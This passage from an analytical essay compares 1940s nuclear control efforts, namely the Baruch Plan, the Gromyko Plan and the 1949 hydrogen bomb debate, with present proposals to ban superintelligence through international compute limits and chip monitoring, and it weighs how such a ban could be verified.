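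The report did not say how the world would punish a violator or when the United States would give up its bombs. According to an official history, the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants deliberately left out punishments because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. The United States would transfer its weapons, materials and plants to the authority in phases, but it would not stop atomic work before the authority existed, and the report set no date for completing the process.

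### What Baruch changed

On 17 March 1946, the day Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes, Truman asked Bernard Baruch to negotiate for the United States at the UN. Baruch was 75, had advised presidents since the First World War, and did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. The appointment dismayed the report's supporters, and Oppenheimer later said he gave up hope that day.

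The Department of Energy's historians identify one major change in Baruch's version, the addition of punishment. Violators would face immediate and certain penalties, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself or an ally. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private industry and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as an opening step. They suggest that he may have wanted to look like the author of the plan, to limit the American loss if it failed, and to protect private companies.

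He presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission with a warning that the delegates had come to choose between "the quick and the dead", the phrase that gave the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) its title. In outline, events would have gone in this order:

1. States sign a treaty that renounces the bomb, creates the authority and fixes the punishments.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's.
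3. The authority takes over dangerous activities and begins to inspect and license the rest.
4. Once this system works, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has, and hands over its remaining technical knowledge.

Baruch set no dates for these steps. If the United States decided during the third step that the system did not yet work well enough, it could stop there, having learned a good deal about Soviet resources and given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

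Acheson thought the language about punishment would ruin any chance of Soviet acceptance and add nothing to the treaty. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to threaten war or do nothing, whatever the Security Council's rules allowed. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that, for this reason, the veto probably had no strategic value. Yet Baruch made the veto a focus of his opposition to the Soviet position.

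### The Gromyko Plan and the question of who moves first

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply on 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech. The Soviet proposal had little in common with the American one beyond the aim of getting rid of atomic weapons, though Guerreschi describes it as "similar".

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the United States gives up its bombs | In phases, with no date | After control is working, with no date | Within three months of the treaty taking force |
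| Who runs dangerous plants | The international authority | The international authority, with more mining in private hands | Each state |
| Inspection | From the start, alongside international ownership | From the start, beginning with a survey of raw materials | Details to follow the ban |
| Punishment | No provision | Certain penalties, with no veto | Each state's own laws, with the veto intact |

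The two governments disagreed mainly about whether inspection or American disarmament should come first. Baruch proposed that the Soviet Union open itself to inspection before the United States disarmed, while Gromyko wanted the United States to disarm first and the details of inspection to be worked out later.

Each government proposed the order of steps that would protect it if the other acted in bad faith and the process broke down halfway. If Baruch's plan had collapsed after the survey, the United States would still have had its bombs and would also have known where Soviet uranium came from and roughly how far Soviet research had got. If Gromyko's plan had collapsed after three months, the United States would have had no bombs and no way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building them.

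The quarrel over the veto had also begun before Baruch's appointment. In December 1945 Byrnes went to Moscow to propose a UN commission on atomic energy, and the Soviet government agreed more readily than he had expected. Its one condition was that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The Department of Energy's historians stress the importance of this condition, because most members of the General Assembly were closer to the United States, while in the Security Council the Soviet Union could veto anything it disliked. Six months later, Baruch asked Moscow to give up that protection.

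The commission voted at the end of December 1946. Ten of its twelve members supported a report that contained Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where it faced a Soviet veto, and in March 1947 the council asked the commission for another report. The commission produced a second report that September and a third in May 1948, in which it admitted that it had reached a stalemate. Both sides had long since given up hope of agreement when the Soviet Union cast a formal veto the following month.

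### Wallace's two cards

The best-known American criticism of the plan came from Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce and a former vice-president, in a letter he wrote to Truman on 23 July 1946. The press printed the letter in September. Truman dismissed Wallace that month, after Wallace criticised the government's firm line towards Moscow in a speech.

Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards. Americans did not know how much uranium and thorium it had or how far its atomic research had progressed. The United States had a much better hand, with a stock of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet it was asking Moscow to show both cards immediately, and would decide only afterwards whether to continue the game. Wallace asked how Americans would have felt about the same offer if the Soviet Union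 had been the one with the bomb.

He wanted the United States to commit in advance to sharing its knowledge and destroying its bombs, either at a set time or once other countries had taken specified actions, so that the decision would no longer depend on American goodwill.

Baruch was furious and said that Wallace had misunderstood the plan. He argued that the treaty would set out the stages, so the United States could not decide alone when to move from one to the next. This correction is fair, but Baruch never proposed a timetable, so a Soviet official reading the plan in 1946 could not tell whether the Americans would disarm in two years or in twenty. Wu describes the commission's treatment of the transition as inconclusive.

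I think most readers of the two plans would agree that Wallace was right about the order of steps, but his criticism supports the missed opportunity argument less than it first appears to.

Wallace found the same fault in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which also began with the Soviet Union's raw materials and left American disarmament for later. A different negotiator presenting the report unaltered would have left out the threats of punishment but kept the sequence Wallace objected to.

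His remedy would also have dealt with only one of Moscow's fears. A fixed timetable would have stopped Washington from delaying forever, but the Soviet Union would still have had to disclose its mines, laboratories and research. The United States could have used the locations to plan bombing raids, and an honest account of the research would have exposed the weapons programme Stalin was trying to finish.

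### What Stalin's papers show

Holloway has since examined cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, most of them from the last three months of 1946. His account, the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, shows that the Soviet position shifted that autumn. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, complained that its "passive defense" made the country look opposed to any verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for not addressing control, and he suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin approved the suggestion two days later.

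The Department of Energy's historians write that neither side showed any inclination to change its position, which is too strong in view of these cables. But Molotov recommended inspection because its absence was embarrassing him, and placing it under the Security Council would have kept it subject to a Soviet veto. Holloway concludes that the two men followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and he also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. Offering a reasonable-sounding alternative to the Baruch Plan helped him do that, whether or not anyone accepted it.

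Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Critics of Stalin tend to rely on the first claim, but the second supports Wallace, since it suggests that Stalin refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their weapons. Gromyko was recalling this late in life and had a reputation to protect, but his account is consistent with what the Soviet government was doing at the time. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, a few days before the vote in New York.

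### Inspection and the control of Soviet industry

A private conversation that autumn offers some evidence that American concessions would not have helped. The Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that his government was not interested in the American proposals and wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. Lindsay concluded that even a halt to American bomb production, one of the more generous concessions open to Washington, would not bring the Soviet Union to accept inspection. But Lindsay worked for Baruch and had reasons to think the plan was not at fault, and one diplomat's remark can't settle what Stalin would have done.

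The two governments also meant different things by control. The Americans had adopted the view of Lilienthal's consultants that inspection would fail unless an international body also owned the dangerous plants. To the Soviet government, international ownership meant that a body with a Western majority would decide where the Soviet Union could build reactors and how much fuel they would get. In June 1947 Gromyko offered periodic inspection of atomic plants but still rejected international ownership. The offer was closer to what the International Atomic Energy Agency later did than to anything in the Baruch Plan, and the Americans considered it far too weak.

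### How far Washington meant its offer

Some historians put much of the blame on the United States. Shane Maddock, in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), argues that Baruch designed the plan as obvious propaganda. Wu, writing much earlier, faulted American policymakers for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and giving too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.

Those who doubt that the United States was willing to compromise have a good deal of evidence. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech. That same month, Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. On 1 August he signed a law that sharply restricted the sharing of atomic information, even with Britain. American officials disagreed about the veto, but the Department of Energy's historians find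 that they never considered concessions on the plan as a whole. The United States was bringing its troops home quickly, and its officials feared the Soviet army in Europe and saw the bomb as the counterweight.

Ford (2025), in *Struggling with The Bomb*, takes the opposite view. He sees every sign that the American proposal was serious, and blames its failure on a Soviet government already racing to build the bomb. The accounts differ partly because they focus on different people. Oppenheimer and Lilienthal clearly believed in their scheme, as Zaidi and Dafoe accept, but by the summer the people in charge of the talks had given up hope of an agreement.

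Soviet unwillingness seems the more important cause, because most of the changes critics suggest would not have overcome it. A timetable would have met Wallace's objection, and a quieter negotiator would have met Acheson's, but neither would have given Stalin a reason to abandon his programme or admit inspectors. American reluctance also mattered. It meant that nobody made Stalin a better offer, and that the Senate might not have approved a treaty by the required two-thirds majority even if the Soviets had accepted it.

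### Whether a treaty without a veto would have succeeded

Guerreschi objects to a permanent member's power to block the adoption of a plan, whereas Baruch and Gromyko were arguing about the power to block punishment once a plan was in force. Abolishing either veto in 1946 would still have left control dependent on Soviet cooperation inside the Soviet Union.

If the Security Council had been able to adopt the plan by majority vote, it would probably have passed, since ten of the commission's twelve members favoured it. The authority would then have asked to survey Soviet uranium, Stalin would have refused, and nobody could have compelled him without threatening war, which a few people in the West did propose. The United States would have been very unlikely to hand its bombs to an authority that could not inspect the Soviet Union. The commission's vote also explains why Moscow insisted on keeping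 its veto, since with only Poland on its side it could expect to lose almost every vote in the new authority.

Guerreschi accepts that the great powers would eventually have to take part, but he wants their approval to be "the end goal and not the starting point." Under the coalition's plan, a group of smaller states would write the treaty, offer economic benefits to those who joined early, and gain influence as it grew. He hopes that the membership of states such as Taiwan, Germany and the Netherlands, which hold important positions in the supply of advanced chips, would give the superpowers a reason to join.

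Guerreschi's precedents are less encouraging than he suggests. The American states of 1787 already shared a congress and had just won a war together, and the new constitution bound only those that ratified it. Rhode Island did not ratify until 1790, after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it. No group of smaller states could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China. Guerreschi also points to the International Criminal Court, which a coalition of small states and non-governmental groups helped to create. It has 124 member states, but the United States, China and Russia are not among them. The court can do useful work without them, but a ban on superintelligence could not work without the United States and China, because the companies most likely to build it are American and Chinese.

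Controlling supplies did not help small countries much in the 1940s either. The richest known uranium came from the Belgian Congo, and the United States and Britain secured it through an agreement with Belgium in 1944. Chip-making equipment is harder to replace than ore, so the Netherlands may have more influence now than Belgium had then, but it would be using it against an ally it depends on for defence.

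The coalition itself seems to have taken this point seriously. In its funding application, it listed insufficient support from the superpowers first among the likely causes of failure, and by turning towards Trump it is now seeking the consent of the two leading states at the start after all. This fits the history better, but it also gives the assembly a much smaller role, since an assembly without vetoes does not help to persuade a president who can stay out.

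The rule that China and the United States may join only together is more useful. It deals with part of the 1946 problem, because neither would have to accept restrictions while the other remained free. Once they had joined, they would still have to agree on what each must reveal or stop doing first. This may be easier than it was for Baruch and Gromyko, since nobody yet has a superintelligence to surrender. However, the American lead in chips would raise a similar question.

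Drawing on the Baruch Plan, Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a limited agency with specific targets, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. The agency began work in 1957, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all built bombs, so it is better evidence for modest controls than for preventive ones.

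The record of 1946 strongly supports the claim that radical proposals received a serious hearing. The United States formally offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons, and ten countries voted for the plan. The claim that a promising option went unexplored has some support, because Washington never offered a dated timetable or the original report without the punishments Baruch added. There is very little evidence that an acceptable deal was available. To show that the world "nearly created" an atomic authority, Guerreschi would need to identify a version of the plan that both Stalin and Truman would have signed, and the cables Holloway describes contain no sign of one.

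## The hydrogen bomb debate and proposals to ban superintelligence before it exists

The United Nations talks on atomic energy had reached a stalemate more than a year before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, and American officials spent the next four months deciding how to respond. Some wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, which they expected to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs.

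This episode comes closest of the three to the situation that advocates of a preventive AI treaty describe. In the autumn of 1949, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb or knew that one could be built. American physicists had worked on the idea since 1942, but the design they had in mind in 1949 later proved unworkable. The two governments could have renounced the weapon without dismantling anything, so they would have had no reason to argue, as Baruch and Gromyko had, about who should disarm first.

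Even so, few writers on AI mention the episode. One exception is Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger*, an opinion article about military AI. It contrasts Oppenheimer's support for international control with the American decision to develop hydrogen bombs, and blames that decision for a vast arms race. It does not mention that the Soviet Union had its own programme, or that Oppenheimer did not recommend negotiating over the superbomb. Writers looking for a past mistake more often choose one from 1945. A 2025 article in The Nation on Trump's AI policy, for example, bases its idea of an "Oppenheimer moment" on the decision at Los Alamos to continue work on the atomic bomb.

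### What the General Advisory Committee recommended

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the superbomb. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none supported the idea. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted the Commission to study how to make more bomb material, to adapt atomic weapons for the battlefield, and to continue work on the "booster", an atomic bomb with a little fusion fuel added to increase its yield.

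Their objection to the superbomb came largely from how it would work. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. In a superbomb, an atomic bomb would make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, hot and dense enough for its nuclei to fuse. Deuterium is cheap, and once the reaction had started, more fuel would mean a bigger explosion. The committee saw no limit to the explosion's size except the difficulty of carrying the bomb to its target. Smaller versions would have no advantage over ordinary atomic bombs, so the only reason to build a superbomb was to destroy hundreds of square miles at once.

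Nobody could tell from theory whether a given design would work. The members wrote that no experiment "short of actual test" would add much to their confidence, and that the work might require many tests. They still thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to commit itself unconditionally against building it, whether or not the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. They thought that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that American atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return if the Soviet Union ever used a superbomb. They hoped to limit war "by example" and believed mankind would be better off if nobody demonstrated that the weapon was possible.

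In a separate opinion, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the superbomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to tell the world that starting to develop it would be wrong, and to invite other nations to join a solemn pledge not to build it. According to the main report, they would have made the American commitment depend on the Soviet government's response. They thought the pledge could be safe even without inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon before relying on it, and others could very probably detect preparations that had reached that stage. If a country cheated anyway, the United States could still retaliate with atomic bombs.

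These scientists had changed their minds about the superbomb before, as *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported research on the weapon during the war and turned against it on moral grounds in late 1945. By early 1947 Fermi was urging work on it again, and Oppenheimer and Conant, despite some doubts, also backed the Commission's efforts until September 1949. After that, Oppenheimer and Conant opposed the weapon even if the Soviet Union went ahead with it, while Fermi reluctantly concluded that the United States would then have to follow.

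As early as 1944, Conant and Vannevar Bush hoped that the prospect of the superbomb might persuade Roosevelt to consider international control. The physicist Edward Teller, the weapon's most consistent supporter, wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that if the superbomb was possible, scientists could only delay it by some years. Teller did not think this ruled out international control, which he expected to be more stable if governments knew the full extent of the danger.

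### Bundy's case for a test ban without inspectors

McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, returned to the Fermi-Rabi proposal in The New York Review of Books in May 1982. He argued that it amounted to a thermonuclear test ban. Each government would have promised not to set off a fusion explosion large enough to release material into the international atmosphere. The United States had just discovered the Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust from the air and could have watched for a thermonuclear test in the same way.

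Such a ban would have avoided the inspection dispute that had divided the two governments since 1946. Stalin would not admit foreign inspectors, and no American president could sign an agreement without a way to verify it. A test ban would have met both conditions, and scientists on both sides could have continued their theoretical work. Bundy admitted he had worked out the details with hindsight, but he thought Fermi and Rabi had supplied the essential idea. When he wrote, governments had observed the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests for almost twenty years without any inspectors.

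Nobody put the idea to Truman. Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their proposal further, and no staff study of it. Truman had asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Commission chairman David Lilienthal to advise him. They brought him their recommendation on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

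The proposal made no progress partly because the committee's members agreed to keep their advice confidential, while supporters of the superbomb lobbied Congress, the Pentagon and the White House. Another reason was the failure of the Baruch Plan, which had left Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer wary of seeming soft on inspection. Oppenheimer warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan looser than the existing American one would cause too much argument inside the government to be ready in time. Bundy also suspected that Oppenheimer had come to dislike the superbomb's supporters so much that he overlooked a possible compromise, in which the government would speed up research, as they wanted, while offering Moscow a ban on tests.

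Bundy thought Truman chose rightly between the two options he was given, which were to give up the superbomb alone or to go ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had persuaded the president that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. But Bundy objected that Truman never heard about a third option. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted it, and thought it enough to point out that neither government had tried.

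He was firmer about the timing, writing that it was "then or never" for this proposal. After a successful test, one side would know that the weapon worked and how to make it. A later ban could slow further development but not take that knowledge away.

Vannevar Bush was the only person Bundy knew of, apart from Fermi and Rabi, who acted on this point. In early 1952 Bush tried to delay the first American test. He took his case as high as Acheson, who thought the programme had too much technical success and political support behind it to change. Nobody asked Truman to postpone the test so that he could make an offer to Moscow. Bundy knew about Bush's attempt first-hand because he had been secretary to the State Department's disarmament panel, on which Bush and Oppenheimer served that year. At Oppenheimer's security clearance hearing in 1954, Bush testified that the test had ended the chance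 of the only kind of agreement with the Soviet Union he had thought possible, one in which any violation would have become known immediately.

The United States carried out the test on 1 November 1952. The device, called Mike, had the explosive force of 10 million tons of TNT.

### York's estimate of the cost of waiting

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought delay would have been disastrous. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, later argued that if the United States had begun work only after a Soviet success, it might never have had time to catch up.

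In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York (1975), a physicist and former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tested that fear against the actual dates. He supposed that the United States had followed the committee's advice, continuing with atomic bombs and the booster but not the superbomb, while the Soviet Union ignored its example. The Americans would have been warned on 12 August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. York did not count this as a superbomb. It yielded a few hundred thousand tons, probably less than a pure atomic bomb the United States had tested the previous November.

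The United States took about two years and nine months to get from Truman's decision to the Mike test. York estimated that the same effort, started in response to the Soviet test of August 1953, would have produced a superbomb by April 1956. He thought September 1955 was also possible, because by 1953 American scientists would have had much better computers, results from the booster test and several more years of theoretical work.

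| | What happened | York's worst plausible case | York's most probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Result | United States three years ahead | Between two months ahead and five months behind | United States roughly one to three years ahead |

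In the worst case, the United States would have been about five months late. York thought this would have made little difference, because a country usually needs several years to turn a prototype into a large stock of weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. It would also have kept its large arsenal of atomic bombs.

York considered a longer Soviet delay more likely because Soviet scientists learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed. He suggested that they could also have learned something about the design from the fallout, but the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov's *Memoirs* (1990) casts doubt on this. Sakharov recalled that colleagues collected fresh snow after the test to look for debris, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain. They still knew that the Americans had succeeded, which may have been enough encouragement.

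Bundy accepted the technical argument but not its political conclusion. Voters and Congress would have punished any president who held back and then had to announce an apparent Soviet breakthrough. A mutual pledge would have reduced this problem, since the president could have accused Moscow of breaking its word. York's dates therefore support the Fermi-Rabi proposal more strongly than they support the unconditional commitment he was defending. If the Soviet Union had signed and then cheated, the United States would have lost a few months at worst.

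York thought American restraint might at best have delayed the superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both in power, and that they might then have agreed to control it. He put the odds of this at much less than even, but considered the possible benefit large enough to justify a small risk.

### How Stalin would probably have responded

The Soviet side is less hopeful. Soviet scientists knew about the possibility of thermonuclear weapons from their own work, from the spy Klaus Fuchs and from occasional American statements. Writing in 1982, when he had to rely on Soviet disclosures, Bundy found no sign that Stalin or his scientists had hesitated. He thought the Soviet decision came at about the same time as Truman's, or possibly earlier.

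Sakharov, who joined the Soviet thermonuclear work in 1948, was in a much better position to know. He wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, from going ahead. He believed that if the United States had abandoned or suspended its own work, they would have seen this as either a trick or a sign of weakness and stupidity. Either way, they would have avoided the supposed trap and used the opportunity to get ahead.

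Sakharov's judgement is strong evidence against the majority's hope of influencing the Soviet Union by example. Acheson doubted at the time that example would work, and Bundy writes that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason for the hope. The judgement is weaker evidence against the Fermi-Rabi proposal, under which the United States would have asked for a promise in return and watched for violations. But a leader who saw American restraint as a trick would probably have been suspicious of an American treaty too.

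Stalin would also have had a practical reason to refuse. In late 1949 the United States had a large stock of atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had tested one. A ban on the superbomb alone would have preserved that lead. Fermi and Rabi pointed out that the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union did not yet have that safeguard.

A more hopeful possibility is that Stalin would have signed because the promise required him to give up little. Nothing in the known Soviet record shows this, but his scientists were years away from testing a true superbomb and could have continued their calculations. Signing might have delayed the weapon until after his death in March 1953, when new leaders could have reconsidered.

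Barton Bernstein, who co-wrote *In Any Light*, also published *Crossing the Rubicon*, a 1989 article on the effort to stop the first test. Its subtitle phrases the missed opportunity to stop the hydrogen bomb as a question. Washington never made an offer, so nobody knows how Moscow would have answered, but the case that an option went unexplored is stronger here than for Bohr's appeal or the Baruch Plan. Fermi and Rabi had a specific proposal with a workable means of verification, and a small change in events, such as one more meeting with Truman, would have been enough for the United States to try it.

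### What the proposed AI treaties would ban

Today's most detailed plan for a comparable ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can show that they know how to build it safely.

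Nobody can measure how close a system is to superintelligence, so the agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) developers can use to train it.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The drafters estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

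To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing ones using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track because few companies make them. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By a rough calculation, they would have to run continuously for two to five years to reach the upper limit, so somebody hiding a cluster of that size could not break the main prohibition quickly.

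The drafters also want to ban some research. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 100, so at that rate, in a little more than four years, an unmonitored training run could achieve what takes 10^24 FLOP today. To prevent this, governments would prohibit work on more capable general systems. They would check compliance partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. This is much more restrictive than the Fermi-Rabi proposal, which would have relied on detecting tests and would not have required monitoring individual scientists.

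Scher (2025) argued in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the plan, that a treaty has to cover the whole world because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. The draft agreement includes estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else did. The agreement therefore provides for export controls and sanctions against countries that do not join, and for stronger measures to disrupt a project if those fail.

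Miotti's plan is less detailed. In his June article, he wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home first and then build a group of countries that would do the same, using export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter others. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

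Some legislators have begun with national bans. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Alex Sobel's British bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. One of Bundy's explanations for 1949, that a test ban had no lobby, does not apply to superintelligence.

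The precedents these advocates cite come mostly from later nuclear history. Besides non-proliferation, Miotti invokes "trust but verify", a phrase Ronald Reagan used about arms control in the 1980s. MIRI researchers also wrote a draft treaty for the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would forbid its parties to develop superintelligence "by any means". Its notes refer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the same website, adds the chemical and biological weapons treaties as examples of how governments can verify compliance.

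These examples show that governments can restrict dangerous technologies and check on each other, but those weapons already existed. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and the treaty let them keep their arsenals. The 1949 proposal more closely resembles a ban on superintelligence, but it is an awkward precedent because nobody tried it and both the United States and the Soviet Union built the hydrogen bomb.

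### Whether AI has anything like a bomb test

Countries could have verified the Fermi-Rabi pledge because no country could be sure it had a superbomb until it tested one, and other countries would have noticed the test. An AI treaty would be much easier to design if building superintelligence also required an unmistakable event that outsiders could detect.

A very large training run is probably the nearest equivalent, since other countries can find the data centres it needs. But satellite images do not show what the chips are doing. A company can use the same building to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one. Scher acknowledges that distinguishing harmless from dangerous uses is one of the difficulties of verification. *An International Agreement* would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, with the hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms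 built into them will eventually reduce the need for inspections.

An AI treaty would therefore need inspectors, which the Fermi-Rabi proposal did not require. In this respect it is closer to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and the rule about 16 chips works like that report's rule about uranium mines outside international control. Inspection also brings back the transparency-security trade-off, since an inspector who can tell what a chip is computing may also learn how a rival's models work.

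Tests of an AI model's abilities are harder for outsiders to detect than hydrogen bomb tests. A developer usually finds out what a new model can do by giving it tasks after training, but this happens inside the company, and outsiders may hear nothing about it. Some advocates hope that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable disaster, will bring governments to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that quite possibly no such event will lead to an adequate response. Even if one did, it would, like the bombing of Hiroshima, show people that the technology was dangerous without necessarily showing that any government had broken its promise.

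AI also leaves less time to respond. York could be calm about a Soviet lead of five months because a country needed years to build an arsenal after its first successful test. A developer can copy an AI model almost immediately after training it, so the MIRI draft would stop the training itself. If a dangerous system already existed, governments would also have to control every use of it, which would require much more intrusive measures.

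Fermi and Rabi also had a fallback if the pledge failed, because the United States could answer a superbomb with atomic bombs. Advocates of an AI ban do not think any country would have a comparable answer to superintelligence. If they are right, a violation that monitors missed would do far more harm than it would have in 1949, and York's reassuring estimate does not apply to AI. But a government would have less reason to cheat if it agreed that superintelligence endangered everyone, including its builder. Stalin had no reason to fear that a Soviet superbomb would turn against him. Miotti relies on this difference when he argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence. His argument depends on both governments believing that they could not control what they had built.

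The line between fission weapons and the superbomb was also somewhat unclear in 1949. The committee wanted to continue with the booster, which used some fusion, and the Soviet bomb of August 1953 also got part of its energy from fusion. A pledge against the superbomb would have needed a rule for these intermediate weapons, and each side would have accused the other of abusing it. But everyone could have recognised the Mike test as a violation. A treaty that limits training has no equally obvious case, because a model just above the limit may behave much like one just below it.

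The deadline for a superintelligence ban is also less clear. Bush knew that he had to act before a scheduled test. Miotti warns that within a few years better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips may make superintelligence possible with resources too small to monitor. Governments could then lose the chance to verify a ban without any single event marking the loss.

### The jet engine objection

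Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks it is much too early for rules of this kind. He has compared them to regulating jet aircraft in the 1920s. On that view, a ban on superintelligence would be like banning jet engines in 1920, 17 years before anyone ran a working one. An official trying to prevent jet accidents in 1920 would not have known what the engines would look like or how they might fail, and a ban could have blocked a very useful invention. Engineers made jets safe by building them, studying the failures and improving the design.

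The objection is serious for the MIRI proposal, which assumes that dangerous systems will continue to need large amounts of computation. The drafters admit that a different approach to AI might need far less, and that their agreement would fail if one succeeded. LeCun expects human-level AI to require something other than today's language models. If he is right, the training limits could restrict language models without stopping the dangerous systems.

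Advocates reply that they fear the usual process of building something and then improving it. An aircraft crash kills the people involved, and engineers learn from it, but *An International Agreement* warns that the hardest safety problems may appear only when AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. It also says that researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Waiting for a clear design could mean waiting until somebody has already built it. By then there would also be more chips to find, and governments might have secret facilities.

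The superbomb shows that uncertainty about a design does not always make a ban premature. The General Advisory Committee did not know how to build the weapon, and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find a working design until 1951. Fermi and Rabi could still identify an event that would break the pledge. Bundy thought that period of uncertainty was the only time a ban could have prevented the weapon altogether. But the superbomb had no known civilian use, so renouncing it would not have deprived the public of anything comparable to jet travel. A ban on more capable AI might mean doing without new medicines and other scientific advances, so it matters a great deal whether the ban covers the right systems.

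Other critics think a ban would cover too much existing AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored the American bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. Legislators could exempt current products by raising the threshold, but developers could then train systems closer to whatever level is dangerous, and nobody knows where that level is.

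## When the same argument is used to justify force

The missed opportunity argument starts from the premise that a government should act before its rival has the weapon, because its choices will be worse afterwards. To argue for a treaty, an advocate must also show that the rival would accept one. Someone who accepts this deadline but thinks the rival will never agree may conclude that the government should threaten or attack the rival. Several people reached that conclusion between 1945 and 1949.

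### Ultimatums and preventive war in the 1940s

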